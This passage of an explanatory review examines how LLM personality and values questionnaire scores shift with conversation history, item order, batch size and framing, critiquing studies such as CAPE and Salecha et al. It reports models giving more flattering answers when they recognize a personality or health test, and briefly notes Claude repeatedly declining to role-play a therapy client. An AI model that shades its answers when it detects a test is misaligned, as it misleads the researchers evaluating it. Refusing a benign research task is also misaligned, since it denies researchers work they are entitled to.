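| Gemini-1.5-Flash | 36.7% → 40.8% | 45.8% → 65.8% | 57.5% → 65.0% |
| Claude-3.5-Haiku | 24.2% → 43.3% | 25.8% → 32.5% | 28.3% → 65.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.3% → 25.8% | 39.2% → 16.7% | 55.0% → 50.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 32.5% → 35.8% | 13.3% → 76.7% | 46.7% → 73.3% |
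| Llama-3.1-405B | 54.2% → 66.7% | 43.3% → 43.3% | 54.2% → 63.3% |

With conversation history, GPT-4-Turbo's agreement across option orders doubled, but its agreement across instructions fell by 20 points. Sandhan and colleagues attribute the drop to heavy training in following instructions, which would make the model react to small differences between them. Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest model, lost agreement in three of the five tests. With history, the largest Llama model's agreement across option wordings fell from 61.7% to 36.7%, although the authors write that history consistently helped in that test.

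Some of the disagreement does not come from the prompts. When GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo answered the same separate items three times at a temperature of zero, their answers varied on 13% and 16% of the items, respectively. The other models' answers varied on at most 7.5%.

The four measures don't always rise and fall together. When the item wording changed, history raised Claude-3.5-Haiku's total agreement rate by almost 37 points, but the measure based on trait scores fell from 83.2 to 66.2. The rescaling may explain this drop. If history brought the five trait scores closer together, rescaling would magnify the small differences that remained.

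### Copying as a source of agreement

Sandhan and colleagues attribute the added agreement to in-context learning from the earlier questions and answers. As evidence, they report that GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers came closer to those it gave with the full history as they gradually increased the number of recent exchanges in its context.

Agreement of this kind can arise without any stable trait. If a model always repeated its first answer, three runs that started with A would have a total agreement rate of 100%, although the model had responded to only one item. If one of the runs started with B instead, the rate would be zero. Copying can therefore raise or lower agreement, depending on how the runs begin. That might explain GPT-4-Turbo's results if the three option orders led to similar opening answers and the three instructions led to different ones, but the experiment didn't test this. Copying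 also means that 120 answers from one conversation are not 120 independent pieces of evidence. In addition, each percentage in the table compares only three runs.

The researchers also tested copying more directly, using false answers. The models had chosen the middle option, "Neither Accurate Nor Inaccurate", for only two or three of the 120 items. When the researchers rewrote the history so that the model appeared to have given this answer to every earlier item, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo chose it for about 30 to 35 items. Gemini-1.5-Flash and Llama-3.1-8B switched to it completely.

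Sandhan and colleagues conclude that the GPT models still rely partly on an intrinsic personality, while the other two models answer purely from the history. The claim about the other two is too strong, because one of them, Gemini, departed less from its separate-item answers than the other three models did when the history contained its own answers. Those answers varied, so there was no single letter for it to repeat, whereas the false history was all C's. The false-history test shows how a uniform history can affect answers, but most histories aren't uniform.

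The middle option, C, also can't show whether the models were copying the letter or maintaining a noncommittal attitude. It means the same thing on reversed items as on ordinary ones, so both behaviors produce identical answers. Filling the history with A's would distinguish the two, because a model maintaining a consistent attitude would then choose a different letter on the reversed items.

The researchers did examine contradictory statements, but without a false history. They picked out 38 pairs of items with similar meanings ("You take charge" and "You try to lead others") and 73 pairs with opposite meanings ("You distrust people" and "You trust what people say"). The models generally gave similar answers to the similar pairs, but they often failed to give opposite answers to the opposite pairs. A model without a stable trait of trusting people would do the same if it copied its earlier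 answers or tended to agree with any statement.

### Shifts in the trait scores

History also changed what the models said about themselves. Sandhan and colleagues subtracted each item's score in one condition from its score in the other, giving a difference between −4 and 4. These differences varied most for GPT-3.5-Turbo, followed by GPT-4-Turbo, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemini-1.5-Flash. The two GPT models also had by far the largest changes in their Big Five profiles, so their own history affected their answers most even though they were the best at resisting a false one.

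A model can therefore have one repeatable profile when it answers the items separately and another when it answers them in a conversation. Repeatability can't show which profile describes the model better, so the researchers used an outside standard: ratings that people had given 32 well-known fictional characters, from works such as *Harry Potter* and *The Big Bang Theory*. They had GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo answer the 44-item Big Five Inventory as each character, then compared the trait scores with people's ratings.

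| | Same answer in three runs | Match with human ratings | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 4.6% | 67.4 | 8.2 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, separate items | 34.8% | 67.9 | 6.9 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, with history | 51.0% | 68.7 | 6.5 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, separate items | 34.6% | 68.6 | 6.7 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, with history | 48.1% | 68.9 | 6.4 |

Conversation history raised agreement between runs by 13 to 16 points but improved the match with human ratings by only about half a point on average. The match measure hardly separates good answers from bad ones, since random answers already score 67.4. The average error is more informative, and it fell by 0.5 for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 0.25 for GPT-4-Turbo. These improvements are small, and the table gives no margin of error for them, so they may not hold up. People rated the characters, so a closer match means a better impersonation of Harry Potter or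 Sheldon Cooper. It doesn't show which condition better describes the model when it answers as itself.

### Three question orders

When the questionnaire is given as one conversation, the order of the items can affect the resulting trait profile. Sandhan and colleagues compared a random order, an order that grouped items by trait, and an order that rotated through the five traits one item at a time. The profiles of GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo stayed about the same. Those of Gemini-1.5-Flash and Llama-3.1-8B changed considerably, especially when the items were grouped by trait.

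The same two models also followed the false history completely, which fits with copying. Grouping puts similar statements next to each other, so it can produce longer runs of the same answer than rotation does. But the experiment didn't vary the answers and the order separately, so this explanation remains a guess.

Kraig Schell and Frederick Oswald published a study of grouped and randomized personality items in 2013. Sandhan and colleagues cite it as showing that people's results are robust to item order, and on that basis they describe the GPT models as human-like in this respect. However, Pawirosetiko (2022), in *Considering construct strength and personality differences on susceptibility to context effects*, found that randomizing the items of a measure raised respondents' scores and grouping them lowered scores, even though randomizing did not change how respondents understood the measure.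 The difference in scores could matter for someone close to the cut-off for a diagnosis.

### Two hundred and fifty orders

Three orders are too few to show how much a score typically varies. Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, used 250 random orders and many more models, most of them with publicly available parameters. They combined the Big Five Inventory with the Short Dark Triad, a 27-item test of manipulativeness, narcissism and psychopathy, giving 71 items in all. With the temperature set to zero, each model received one statement at a time and replied with a digit from 1 to 5. The earlier exchanges stayed in the context.

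The answers varied with the order of the questions. Tosato and colleagues measured this by the standard deviation of the answers to each item across orders. Larger models varied less, but even those with over 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3 points. An item that gets a 5 in 90% of the orders and a 4 in the other 10% has a standard deviation of 0.3. That variation is small for one item, and much of it may average out in a trait score. But they also report variation of up to 20% of the scale's range, or 0.8 points, from order alone.

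Part of the larger models' steadiness may come from the limits of the scale. They scored higher on agreeableness and lower on neuroticism than smaller models, often beyond the range typical of people, and an answer already at 5 can't go any higher. Tosato and colleagues raise this possibility in the published version of the paper.

The researchers also considered whether the answers varied because the items were unsuitable for a machine. They rewrote the items that assume a human life, changing "Is depressed, blue" to "Focuses on negative aspects", for example. The answers varied about as much as before.

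### Why history helps some models and not others

To measure the effect of conversation history, Tosato and colleagues wrote 100 paraphrases of each item and compared how much the answers varied with and without history. They couldn't do this by reordering the questions, because order has no effect when each question is asked in a fresh context. History greatly increased the variation in the 19 models below 50 billion parameters and reduced it in the four larger models. Across the models, the change in an item's standard deviation ranged from a drop of roughly 0.2 points to a rise of roughly 0.8.

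Both results are highly statistically significant, but the test for the large models counts each model's answer pattern on each item as a separate observation, so its 284 observations come from only four models. Those four models come from only two families, Llama and Qwen. The finding is therefore solid for those models but tentative for large models in general.

CAPE's results for reworded items fit the same pattern. Conversation history lowered agreement slightly for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and raised it for the two larger ones. One explanation is that a paraphrase sometimes changes an early answer, and a small model then carries the change into later answers, while a large model uses the earlier exchanges to respond more consistently. *Personality at Scale* (2024), an earlier paper from the same group (Tosato, Lemay and colleagues), found that history made large models' answers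 steadier only when the models received the items one at a time.

Conversation history seems to make *reasoning models*, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, less consistent. Sandhan and colleagues tested one, DeepSeek-R1, and its total agreement rate fell from 64.2% with separate items to 14.2% with history. Their analysis suggests that the model tried different strategies in different runs, sometimes looking for the pattern the user expected and sometimes following the majority of its earlier answers. They therefore left it out of their main experiments, so their general finding that history improves consistency applies to models that answer directly.

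Tosato and colleagues found the same tendency more widely. When the conversation history was kept and the question order was shuffled, answers from Qwen3, DeepSeek and Claude models varied more with reasoning than without it, and answers from OpenAI's GPT-OSS models varied more as reasoning effort increased. In the GPT-OSS and most of the Qwen3 models, reasoning also made the model more certain of each answer, even though its answers varied more between runs. Some of the extra variation may be chance, because the tests used a temperature of 0.6 and a long chain of thought gives random sampling many more opportunities to change the answer.

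All of CAPE's main models date from 2024 or earlier. The newest in the larger study are Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025, and the researchers used them only to compare reasoning with direct answers. Developers have released several generations of models since then. Because the effect reversed between small and large models, newer models may not behave like either group.

### Repeatable answers and stable traits

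More recent work supports the distinction between giving an answer consistently and having the trait it describes. *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026) had models play patients and fill in a standard eating disorder questionnaire in 50 separate conversations. For 30% of the combinations of item and condition, the score was the same in all 50 runs. But the overall scores tended to be higher than the published scores of the patients the models were imitating, and for four of the five models tested in a longer conversation, they rose further over nine neutral exchanges.

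A stable questionnaire score can also conceal a change in behaviour. In *Stable Personas* (2026), models played people who had a characteristic to a low, moderate or high degree. Between turns 6 and 18 of a conversation, the models' ratings of themselves rose by at most 0.2 points on average. Over the same turns, observers' ratings of how strongly the high-intensity personas displayed the characteristic fell by 2.7 to 4 points, depending on the format of the persona description.

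Separate questions have a similar weakness. *PTCBENCH* (2026) measured the personality of several systems five times under neutral conditions and found very little variation. The scores shifted when the researchers placed the systems in different locations or life events. The changes were moderate for plain language models, but the conscientiousness score of AutoGen, a framework that combines several model-driven agents, fell by nearly 20 points in several locations. The neutral scores were good measurements of the neutral condition but did not predict these shifts.

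### Are separate questions unrealistic?

Sandhan and colleagues call questioning in fresh contexts the "Disney World" test, because it removes the conversation that shapes a model's answers in real use. In their example, a tutoring program could drift from its intended personality over a long session with a student, and testing it only in fresh contexts would not reveal the drift. The argument is sound, though limited, and their results show that a score from separate items may not apply to a conversation.

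But giving the questionnaire as one conversation is artificial too. Few students would give a tutor a hundred personality statements and want only a single letter in reply to each. The transcript is almost entirely repeated answers in the same format, which is the situation most likely to encourage copying. The size of the shift in a 120-item questionnaire is therefore little evidence of how large the shift would be after an hour-long algebra lesson. Sandhan and colleagues partly accept this, describing the questionnaire as a controlled first step and leaving open-ended conversations to later work.

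Fresh contexts are also part of ordinary use, since every new chat begins with one. Someone who opens a chatbot and asks its opinion on a moral question is doing much the same thing as a researcher who asks a single item. One long conversation is more realistic when a model stands in for a person filling in a survey, because people remember the earlier items. The right condition therefore depends on what the researcher wants to estimate.

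Asking each question in a fresh context also fails to remove the effects of the instruction's format and the order of the answer options. *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality* (Gupta, Song and Anumanchipalli, 2023) tested ChatGPT and three Llama 2 models on 300 items under three instructions, each taken from an earlier study of personality in language models. The instructions asked for the same thing in different formats, but trait scores usually differed significantly between them. Reversing the answer scale also changed the scores, although the human studies the paper cites found no such effect. In CAPE, when GPT-3.5-Turbo answered the 120 items separately, it gave the same answer under all three option orders to only 14 of them.

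## One item, a batch or the whole questionnaire in view

Researchers can also put several items in one message and ask a model for a list of answers. Even the first answer can then depend on the last item, which can't happen in a conversation that adds one item at a time.

Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, gave models a 100-item Big Five questionnaire, varying the batch size from 1 to 20 items and starting a fresh context for each batch. The models rated each item from 1 to 5. They repeated the process 30 times. GPT-4's scores changed as follows:

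| Trait | One item per prompt | Twenty items per prompt | Change in human standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | 1.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | 1.42 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | 0.89 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | 1.20 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | 1.11 |

People generally think it better to score high on the first four traits and low on neuroticism. All five of GPT-4's scores moved in the preferred direction, by 0.82 points on average. That is 1.20 human standard deviations, about the distance from an average person to someone who scores higher than 88% of people. Salecha and colleagues conclude that the models have *social desirability bias*, the tendency to give answers that make a good impression.

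The other models' scores moved in the same direction between batches of 1 and 10 items. The average change was 0.71 points for GPT-4, 0.67 for Llama 3, 0.41 for Claude 3 Opus, 0.34 for GPT-3.5, 0.22 for Claude 3 Haiku and 0.12 for Llama 2. Each company's larger or newer model changed more. All of these models date from early 2024 or before.

The one-item scores don't necessarily reflect more honest answers than the batch scores do. They are all fairly close to 3, the middle of the scale, and none of the batch scores is closer. A model could produce the same table by hedging when it gets a single statement about itself and taking a clearer position when it gets twenty.

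### Recognizing a personality test

A batch of items may shift the answers because models can recognize the test from it. Salecha and colleagues showed models five random items from a personality survey and asked where they came from. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 correctly identified the source as a personality survey more than 90% of the time, compared with 55% for PaLM 2 and 45% for GPT-3.5.

The researchers also told GPT-4 in the prompt that it was completing a Big Five personality survey. With a single item, its answers then moved towards the desirable end of the scale about as far as they did with five items when it wasn't told.

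This is the better evidence of the two, because a prompt with one item contains no earlier answers to copy or stay consistent with. It shows that naming the test is enough to shift the answers, but not that a batch shifts them for the same reason, since different causes can have effects of similar size. The comparison between models adds little support. Claude 3 recognized the survey about twice as often as GPT-3.5, yet the larger Claude 3 model's scores changed only slightly more than GPT-3.5's, and the smaller one's changed less.

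The wording of a single item can also reveal what it measures. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) compared the original items of a 40-item values questionnaire with versions that gave fewer cues to the value being measured. With fewer cues, models answered less consistently across items meant to measure the same value. Instruction tuning, the training that turns a basic model into an assistant, seemed to strengthen the pattern of answers typical of each value on the original items but not on the altered ones. Some of the consistency that looks like a stable value may therefore come from recognizable wording, which remains even when each item is asked in a fresh context.

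### Reversed statements and shuffled items

A larger batch might simply make a model more likely to agree with any item, a tendency called *acquiescence*. Agreeing with "I make friends easily" raises an extraversion score, so more agreement could look like a more desirable personality. To test this, Salecha and colleagues wrote one version of the questionnaire in which agreeing with an item always raised the trait score and another in which it always lowered the score.

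GPT-4's scores changed by an average of 0.76 points when all the items counted towards their traits and 0.37 when all were reversed. If acquiescence explained everything, reversing the items would have reversed the changes too, but the scores still moved towards the desirable end. Acquiescence doesn't fully explain the smaller change either. The ordinary questionnaire mixes both kinds of item, so its change should have fallen between the other two, but it was 0.81. Reversal was the only measure Salecha and colleagues tried that reduced the bias, and they note that people also respond somewhat differently to reversed items.

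The bias was about the same whether the researchers kept the items in their original order, shuffled them within each trait or shuffled all 100. They take this as a sign that there were no significant question-order effects. That conclusion is broader than the test, which compared only the average bias. Individual answers could have differed between orders and cancelled out, and Tosato and colleagues later found answers that did vary with order.

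Shuffling a questionnaire changes the order of the items but not how many the model is shown at once. If showing the full questionnaire shifts the answers, averaging over a thousand random orders will give a precise estimate of the shifted score. To detect the shift, the researcher has to vary the number of items shown together.

The usual reliability checks would not have revealed the bias either. GPT-4's bias persisted when the researchers paraphrased the items or changed the temperature, and the models' answers met the usual standards of internal consistency for questionnaires. Salecha and colleagues expect similar results from other tests as well known as the Big Five, but not necessarily from obscure tests or from questions with no obviously better answer.

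### Anxiety, depression and drinking

*Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models* (O'Malley, 2026) reports a similar comparison with four health questionnaires. In April 2025, O'Malley asked four OpenAI models to answer as a random member of the public. Each model answered every questionnaire 100 times with each item in a fresh context and 100 times with all the items in one prompt. The table gives the range of average scores across the models.

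| Questionnaire | One item at a time | All items together | Published human average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety (GAD-7, maximum 21) | 13.0–15.8 | 7.6–10.1 | about 3 |
| Depression (PHQ-9, maximum 27) | 13.5–17.5 | 5.6–11.2 | about 3 |
| Alcohol (AUDIT), GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | 2.5–3.0 | 2.7–5.2 | 3.8 |
| Alcohol (AUDIT), o1 and o1-mini | 11.7–13.1 | 7.2–10.3 | 3.8 |
| Healthy lifestyle (FANTASTIC, maximum 100) | 59.6–64.4 | 70.8–75.2 | 73.9 |

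In 14 of the 16 combinations of model and questionnaire, the answers were significantly healthier when the model saw all the items. Both exceptions were on the alcohol questionnaire, where GPT-4o's score hardly changed and GPT-4o mini reported more drinking when it saw all the items. The direction of the effect can therefore differ between models and topics, so no single correction would remove it.

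O'Malley calls the pattern social desirability bias, but he gives two other explanations that his design can't exclude. A longer clinical prompt might lead a model to give more formal, clinical answers, or a mix of positive and negative items might pull its answers towards the middle. He also considers whether the one-item scores merely reflect a habit of choosing a middle option. That could explain part of the high anxiety and depression scores, but not the alcohol scores, which were near the bottom of the scale for two models and much higher for the other two. He favours the explanation that the models recognize the test, mainly because Salecha and colleagues got a shift from one labelled item. He suggests testing this more directly by surrounding the health items with neutral filler, which would keep the prompt the same length but make the test harder to recognize.

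The desirable answers may have been the more realistic ones here, which complicates calling them biased. Most of the scores from full questionnaires were closer to the human averages than the one-item scores were. When the four models saw one item at a time, they all reported moderate to severe anxiety, which a random member of the public probably doesn't have. O'Malley didn't compare the scores with the human figures statistically, because those figures come from particular populations and his prompt specified no age, sex or country.

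### When batches improve predictions

Surveys of real people give a better standard of accuracy. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SCBO*, had models predict how individual respondents to four large British, American and international surveys had answered. Each prompt contained a description of the respondent and some of that person's other answers. They compared asking one question per prompt with asking a batch, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Qwen3.7-Max and GPT-4.1.

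Batching generally made the predictions more accurate, used less than half as many tokens and was 3.3 to 14 times faster. Li and colleagues grouped questions on similar subjects and put the ones they expected to be easier first, so that good early predictions could inform harder ones later. For example, a respondent's view of the importance of religion helps to predict their view of same-sex marriage.

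Carryover may not explain the gain, though. A batch also pooled the sample answers selected for its questions, which gave the model more information about the respondent when it predicted each answer. Predicting a stranger's answer is also a different task from describing oneself, so an influence between items that helps with prediction could still distort a self-description.

Cost is another reason to use batches. Li and colleagues estimate that predicting every answer in the World Values Survey one question at a time, which would take about 25 million predictions, would cost at least $11,126 with GPT-6 Astra and $58,552 with Claude Fable 5.

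### Clinical questionnaires for models in therapy

Models that recognize a test don't always give healthier answers. Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Takes the Couch*, cast ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini as psychotherapy clients. A researcher playing the therapist asked the models open questions about their past, fears and relationships, then gave them more than twenty standard questionnaires while they stayed in the client role. Claude repeatedly declined to take part as a client.

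The researchers gave each questionnaire in two formats, with one item per turn or with all the items in a single prompt. The item-by-item turns were all in the same conversation, so the comparison is between seeing the items gradually and seeing them all at once. The table gives the scores for anxiety (GAD-7, from 0 to 21) and worry (the Penn State Worry Questionnaire, from 16 to 80).

| Product | Anxiety, item by item | Anxiety, all at once | Worry, item by item | Worry, all at once |
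|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, extended thinking | 12 | 0 | 80 | 16 |
| ChatGPT, standard | 7 | 0 | 47 | 16 |
| Grok 4 Expert | 7 | 0 | 27 | 16 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 7 | 7 | 51 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 15 | 19 | 76 | 80 |
| Gemini 3.0 Fast | 7 | 16 | 49 | 76 |

With extended thinking, ChatGPT went from the highest possible worry score to the lowest. Gemini's scores rose. Khadangi and colleagues report that ChatGPT and Grok often recognized a questionnaire when they saw all of it and then gave answers near the healthy end of the scale. Gemini often kept reporting severe symptoms after recognizing one.

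A possible explanation is that a model that recognizes a test knows what it measures, but picks answers that fit the role it is playing. A job candidate and a patient seeking treatment could both recognize an anxiety questionnaire, but the candidate would have a reason to understate their anxiety and the patient to overstate it. If so, Gemini stayed closer to the role of a troubled client than ChatGPT did. The experiment didn't test this explanation, and some of the smaller differences may be due to chance because each cell has only one score.

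### The therapist's manner

Another experiment varied the interviewer's approach in 100 sessions. Each session began with thirteen open questions and two unrelated tasks, and then presented the GAD-7 one item at a time.

| Interview style | Average anxiety score | Sessions in the moderate or severe range |
|---|---|---|
| Warm, supportive therapist | 13.1 | 80% |
| Cognitive therapist who asks the model to reframe each answer | 14.0 | 96% |
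| Neutral, structured interviewer | 0.04 | 0% |
| Interviewer who invites the model to say it has no feelings | 0.00 | 0% |

When the researchers asked about the test after the seventh item, the models correctly named it as the GAD-7 in all 100 sessions. Recognition alone therefore can't explain a difference of 13 or 14 points. But the models may not yet have identified the test when they answered the first item.

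The four styles differed in more than warmth. The neutral interviewer called the model a respondent and never mentioned therapy. After each of the thirteen answers, the cognitive therapist told the model to find a part of the answer that sounded like a general negative belief. The last style asked the model to describe its design and constraints if talk of feelings would be misleading. These instructions nearly told the model what kind of answer to give.

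When the models reached the questionnaire, their context also contained thirteen of their own answers, written in the style the instructions called for. A model that had just described its fears at length may have rated its anxiety to match. The researchers didn't test the models on the GAD-7 with the same instructions but without the thirteen answers, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the interviewer's manner from the effect of the resulting conversation.

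### Removing the conversation history

Khadangi and colleagues tested conversation history directly, but with open questions instead of a questionnaire. In 200 sessions, five versions of ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini answered eleven questions about themselves, such as "If you had a recurring fear, what would it be?" Half the sessions were continuous conversations. In the other half, the researchers opened a new chat for every question and repeated only the role instructions. They also varied whether the session was therapy or a biographical interview, and whether the interviewer was warm or restrained.

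Coders who didn't know which condition each answer came from marked it for eleven recurring themes, including training, shame, fear of replacement and worth that depends on being useful. The outcome was the total number of themes per session, which hardly changed when the history was removed. The difference was 0.13 in Hedges' *g* (the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread within the groups), with a 95% interval from −0.15 to 0.41. This interval excludes a difference of 0.5 or more in either direction, but not one of 0.3.

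History did affect how the answers developed. The number of themes rose by 0.044 with each question in continuous conversations and fell by 0.037 in fresh chats. The fall must reflect the questions themselves, since those answers had no history. The difference between the two trends was statistically clear. Results also varied by product, which the pooled result doesn't show. Grok Fast mentioned clearly more themes with history, while the results for the other four versions were too uncertain to show an effect in either direction.

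Two of the paper's supporting comparisons are less informative than they look. The first answers contained 2.33 themes on average in both conditions, which Khadangi and colleagues present as evidence against a build-up during the conversation. But a first answer has no history in either condition, so the two averages should match whatever effect history has. The average does show that the themes did not need a long conversation to appear, because it was well above zero. The second comparison uses the last question, which asked the model what themes it had noticed repeating in the earlier conversation. Answers in fresh chats contained 25% fewer themes, but a fresh chat had no earlier conversation to describe.

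The questions may largely explain why the overall effect was small. Several of them ask about fear, failure, pressure or an inner critic, so each one prompts the same themes by itself, and the conversation history adds little. The role instructions also stayed in place in every fresh chat, and the researchers counted which themes appeared, not how strongly the model expressed them.

The result therefore applies only to the themes in these products' open-ended self-descriptions, which changed little on average when earlier questions and answers were removed. It doesn't show that history has little effect on numerical ratings, which changed considerably with history in CAPE, or on choices between two options, which the models didn't make here.

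In another experiment, the researchers left the transcript in place and told the models halfway through to answer afresh, without treating their earlier self-descriptions as facts. The number of themes per answer fell by 0.67, with the largest drop for Gemini, but the session total was not clearly lower than in uninterrupted sessions. A message correcting the model's account of itself produced no detectable reduction, perhaps because it mentioned shame, fear and punishment. These estimates are imprecise, with only 25 sessions per condition.

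### Choosing between equally desirable statements

A questionnaire can also be designed so that no answer looks better than another. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) built a Big Five inventory from pairs of statements that are equally flattering or equally unflattering. One pair is "Respect others" and "Remain calm under pressure", and another is "Get back at others" and "Shirk my duties". The respondent indicates on a scale from 1 to 7 which statement is more accurate and by how much. Psychologists call this a *graded forced-choice* format.

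To match the statements, Okada and colleagues had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rate the desirability of each one from 1 to 9, thirty times each. As a check, they had the two models rate 100 personality adjectives, and the results correlated at 0.95 with people's ratings. An optimization program then chose 30 pairs of statements about different traits. The ratings within each pair differed by at most 0.18 points.

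Simply counting the choices would not give usable trait scores, because any choice that raises one trait's count has to lower another's. The researchers instead used a statistical model in which each statement has an appeal *u* that depends on the respondent's trait score. The answer to a pair depends on the difference between the two:

(u of the right statement − u of the left statement) / √2.

If a wish to make a good impression increases the appeal of both statements by the same amount, it doesn't change the difference between them. On an ordinary scale, where the respondent rates each statement separately, it still affects the ratings.

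Okada and colleagues tested the inventory on nine models from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 families. Each model answered twice as each of 50 invented people with known personalities, once told to be honest and once told to make a really good impression. The researchers presented the 60 statements in pairs and also had the models rate them separately.

With separate ratings, the instruction to impress moved scores significantly towards the desirable end for every model on every trait, 45 results in all. These shifts were about as large as those in studies of people told to fake. With matched pairs, only 4 of the 45 changes were significant. The changes also became substantially smaller for most models, which matters more than the count because a real change can fail to reach significance in a sample of 50. Some models still shifted measurably.

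The pairs recovered the personalities that the researchers had assigned somewhat less accurately. For most models, the correlation between the assigned and estimated scores stayed above 0.5, but it was often higher with separate ratings. Part of the difference may come from having half as much data, since 60 statements yield 60 ratings but only 30 comparisons.

This is good evidence that matched pairs limit deliberate faking by a model in an assigned role. The batch-size effect is a different problem, because Salecha and colleagues never asked their models to impress anyone. Okada and colleagues showed one statement or one pair per request, so they didn't test whether pairs also reduce the shift caused by seeing many items. Matched pairs offer no obvious protection against copying either.

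## Unrelated conversation before a values questionnaire

A game of chess is useful before a values questionnaire because a model can infer almost nothing from it about what the researcher wants to know, whereas it can infer a lot from questionnaire items. The game also contains no earlier answers for the model to copy or stay consistent with, and none of the arguments it might learn from in a relevant discussion. If the model's stated values still depend on the topic of the earlier conversation, the more likely cause is the conversation's tone or the role it suggests.

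In *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives*, Kovač, Sawayama and colleagues (2023) ran this test on ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo-0301). They gave it no persona, so they measured its default answers.

### The questionnaire and the conversations

The researchers used the Portrait Values Questionnaire, which psychologists have tested in many countries. It has 40 short descriptions of a person, such as someone who likes to think up new ideas and do things in his own original way. Respondents rate how similar they are to each person on a six-point scale from "Not like me at all" to "Very much like me". The answers give scores for ten values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence (care for the people close to oneself) and universalism (concern for all people and for nature).

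ChatGPT answered each questionnaire item separately, after a short conversation with GPT-4, which played a human user. The researchers wrote the user's first message, which set one of five topics: an opening chess move, a question about the Battle of Hastings, an invitation to write a poem together, a sentence to check for grammar, or a request for a joke. The two models exchanged five more messages, and the item followed as the user's next message. The researchers repeated the process 50 times with the answer options in different random orders, giving 50 sets of scores for each topic.

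The topic significantly changed the average score for all ten values. In similar experiments, the researchers put a Wikipedia paragraph about a music genre before the item, or wrote the item as computer code or in another text format. The music paragraphs changed the average scores for nine of the ten values (all except power), and the formats changed the scores for all ten.

### Three kinds of stability

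Psychologists who study how people's values change over time distinguish three kinds of stability, and Kovač and colleagues apply them to models. *Mean-level stability* means the average score for a value stays the same. *Rank-order stability* means the ranking of respondents on a value stays the same, so whoever cared most about tradition before still does. *Ipsative stability* means the ranking of values within one respondent stays the same, so a person who put tradition above power still does.

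In this invented example, three personas answer once after a chess game and once after a joke:

| Persona | Benevolence | Tradition | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 → 4 | 3 → 3 | 1 → 2 |
| B | 5 → 5 | 3 → 3 | 2 → 2 |
| C | 4 → 6 | 3 → 3 | 2 → 1 |
| **Average** | **5 → 5** | **3 → 3** | **1.7 → 1.7** |

The averages don't change, so mean-level stability is perfect. Every persona still puts benevolence first, tradition second and power last, so ipsative stability is perfect too. But the ranking of the personas on benevolence is reversed. A is the most benevolent after the chess conversation and the least benevolent after the joke. A researcher who looked only at the averages would conclude that the conversation had no effect.

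Rank-order stability can also hold when the other two fail. If A, B and C each scored 3 points lower on benevolence, its average would drop and it would no longer come clearly first for any of them, but A would still score above B, and B above C.

The usual measure for both kinds of ranking is a correlation, *r*, which is 1 when the two sets of scores match perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. The usual measure for averages is Cohen's *d*, which, like Hedges' *g*, divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation within the groups.

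### Large effects and small spreads

Kovač and colleagues compared ChatGPT's changes with effect sizes from studies of people whose values had years to change, or whom researchers had deliberately tried to influence. The table gives the largest change in any value, regardless of direction.

| Comparison | Largest *d* |
|---|---|
| Children, over two years | 0.30 |
| Young adults, from age 20 to 28 | 0.53 |
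| Adolescents, after a film meant to promote certain values | 0.52 |
| Young adults, after reading that people are kinder than most realize | 0.53 |
| ChatGPT, two music paragraphs | 2.89 |
| ChatGPT, two conversation topics | 4.33 |
| ChatGPT, two text formats | 5.86 |

The 5.86 is the difference in power scores between items written as ordinary chat and items written as C++ code, which scored higher, so it did not come from a conversation. ChatGPT's maximum also comes from 350 comparisons and the human maximum from only 31, which favours a larger maximum for ChatGPT. But the conversation result doesn't depend on one extreme case, since about three quarters of the 100 comparisons between conversation topics gave a *d* above 0.53.

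However, the figures of 5.86 and 0.53 don't show that ChatGPT's values changed eleven times as much as people's, because the standard deviations behind them measure different things. In the human studies, the standard deviation measures how much people differ from one another. ChatGPT is a single respondent, so its standard deviation measures only how much its scores vary when the answer options are reordered. Kovač and colleagues treat the 50 answer orders as if they were 50 participants, and acknowledge that the analogy is imperfect.

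Suppose the average power score rises from 3.0 to 3.5. If the standard deviation among people is 1, then *d* is 0.5. If a model's 50 scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, the same half-point rise gives a *d* of 5. So a small shift produces a very large *d* when a model answers almost identically every time.

The same arithmetic can make an erratic model look stable. Kovač and colleagues compared six models across text formats. OpenAssistant was the most stable by average *d*, at 0.38, and the ChatGPT model was the least stable, at 1.40. But in another of their experiments, OpenAssistant's scores varied much more across answer orders, with roughly 4 to 11 times the variance of ChatGPT's, which could explain much of that gap. Zephyr, a small open model, had the second-lowest *d*, at 0.43, but the worst rank-order and ipsative stability of the six.

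Rank-order stability is even harder to compare with the human results in this study. The correlation was 0.36 for ChatGPT across conversation topics and 0.57 for the children over two years. But ChatGPT's "respondents" are different answer orders, so its correlation measures whether the same orders produced high scores after each topic. If answer order had no effect on a model's scores, there would be no differences between these respondents to rank.

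### What the conversations contained

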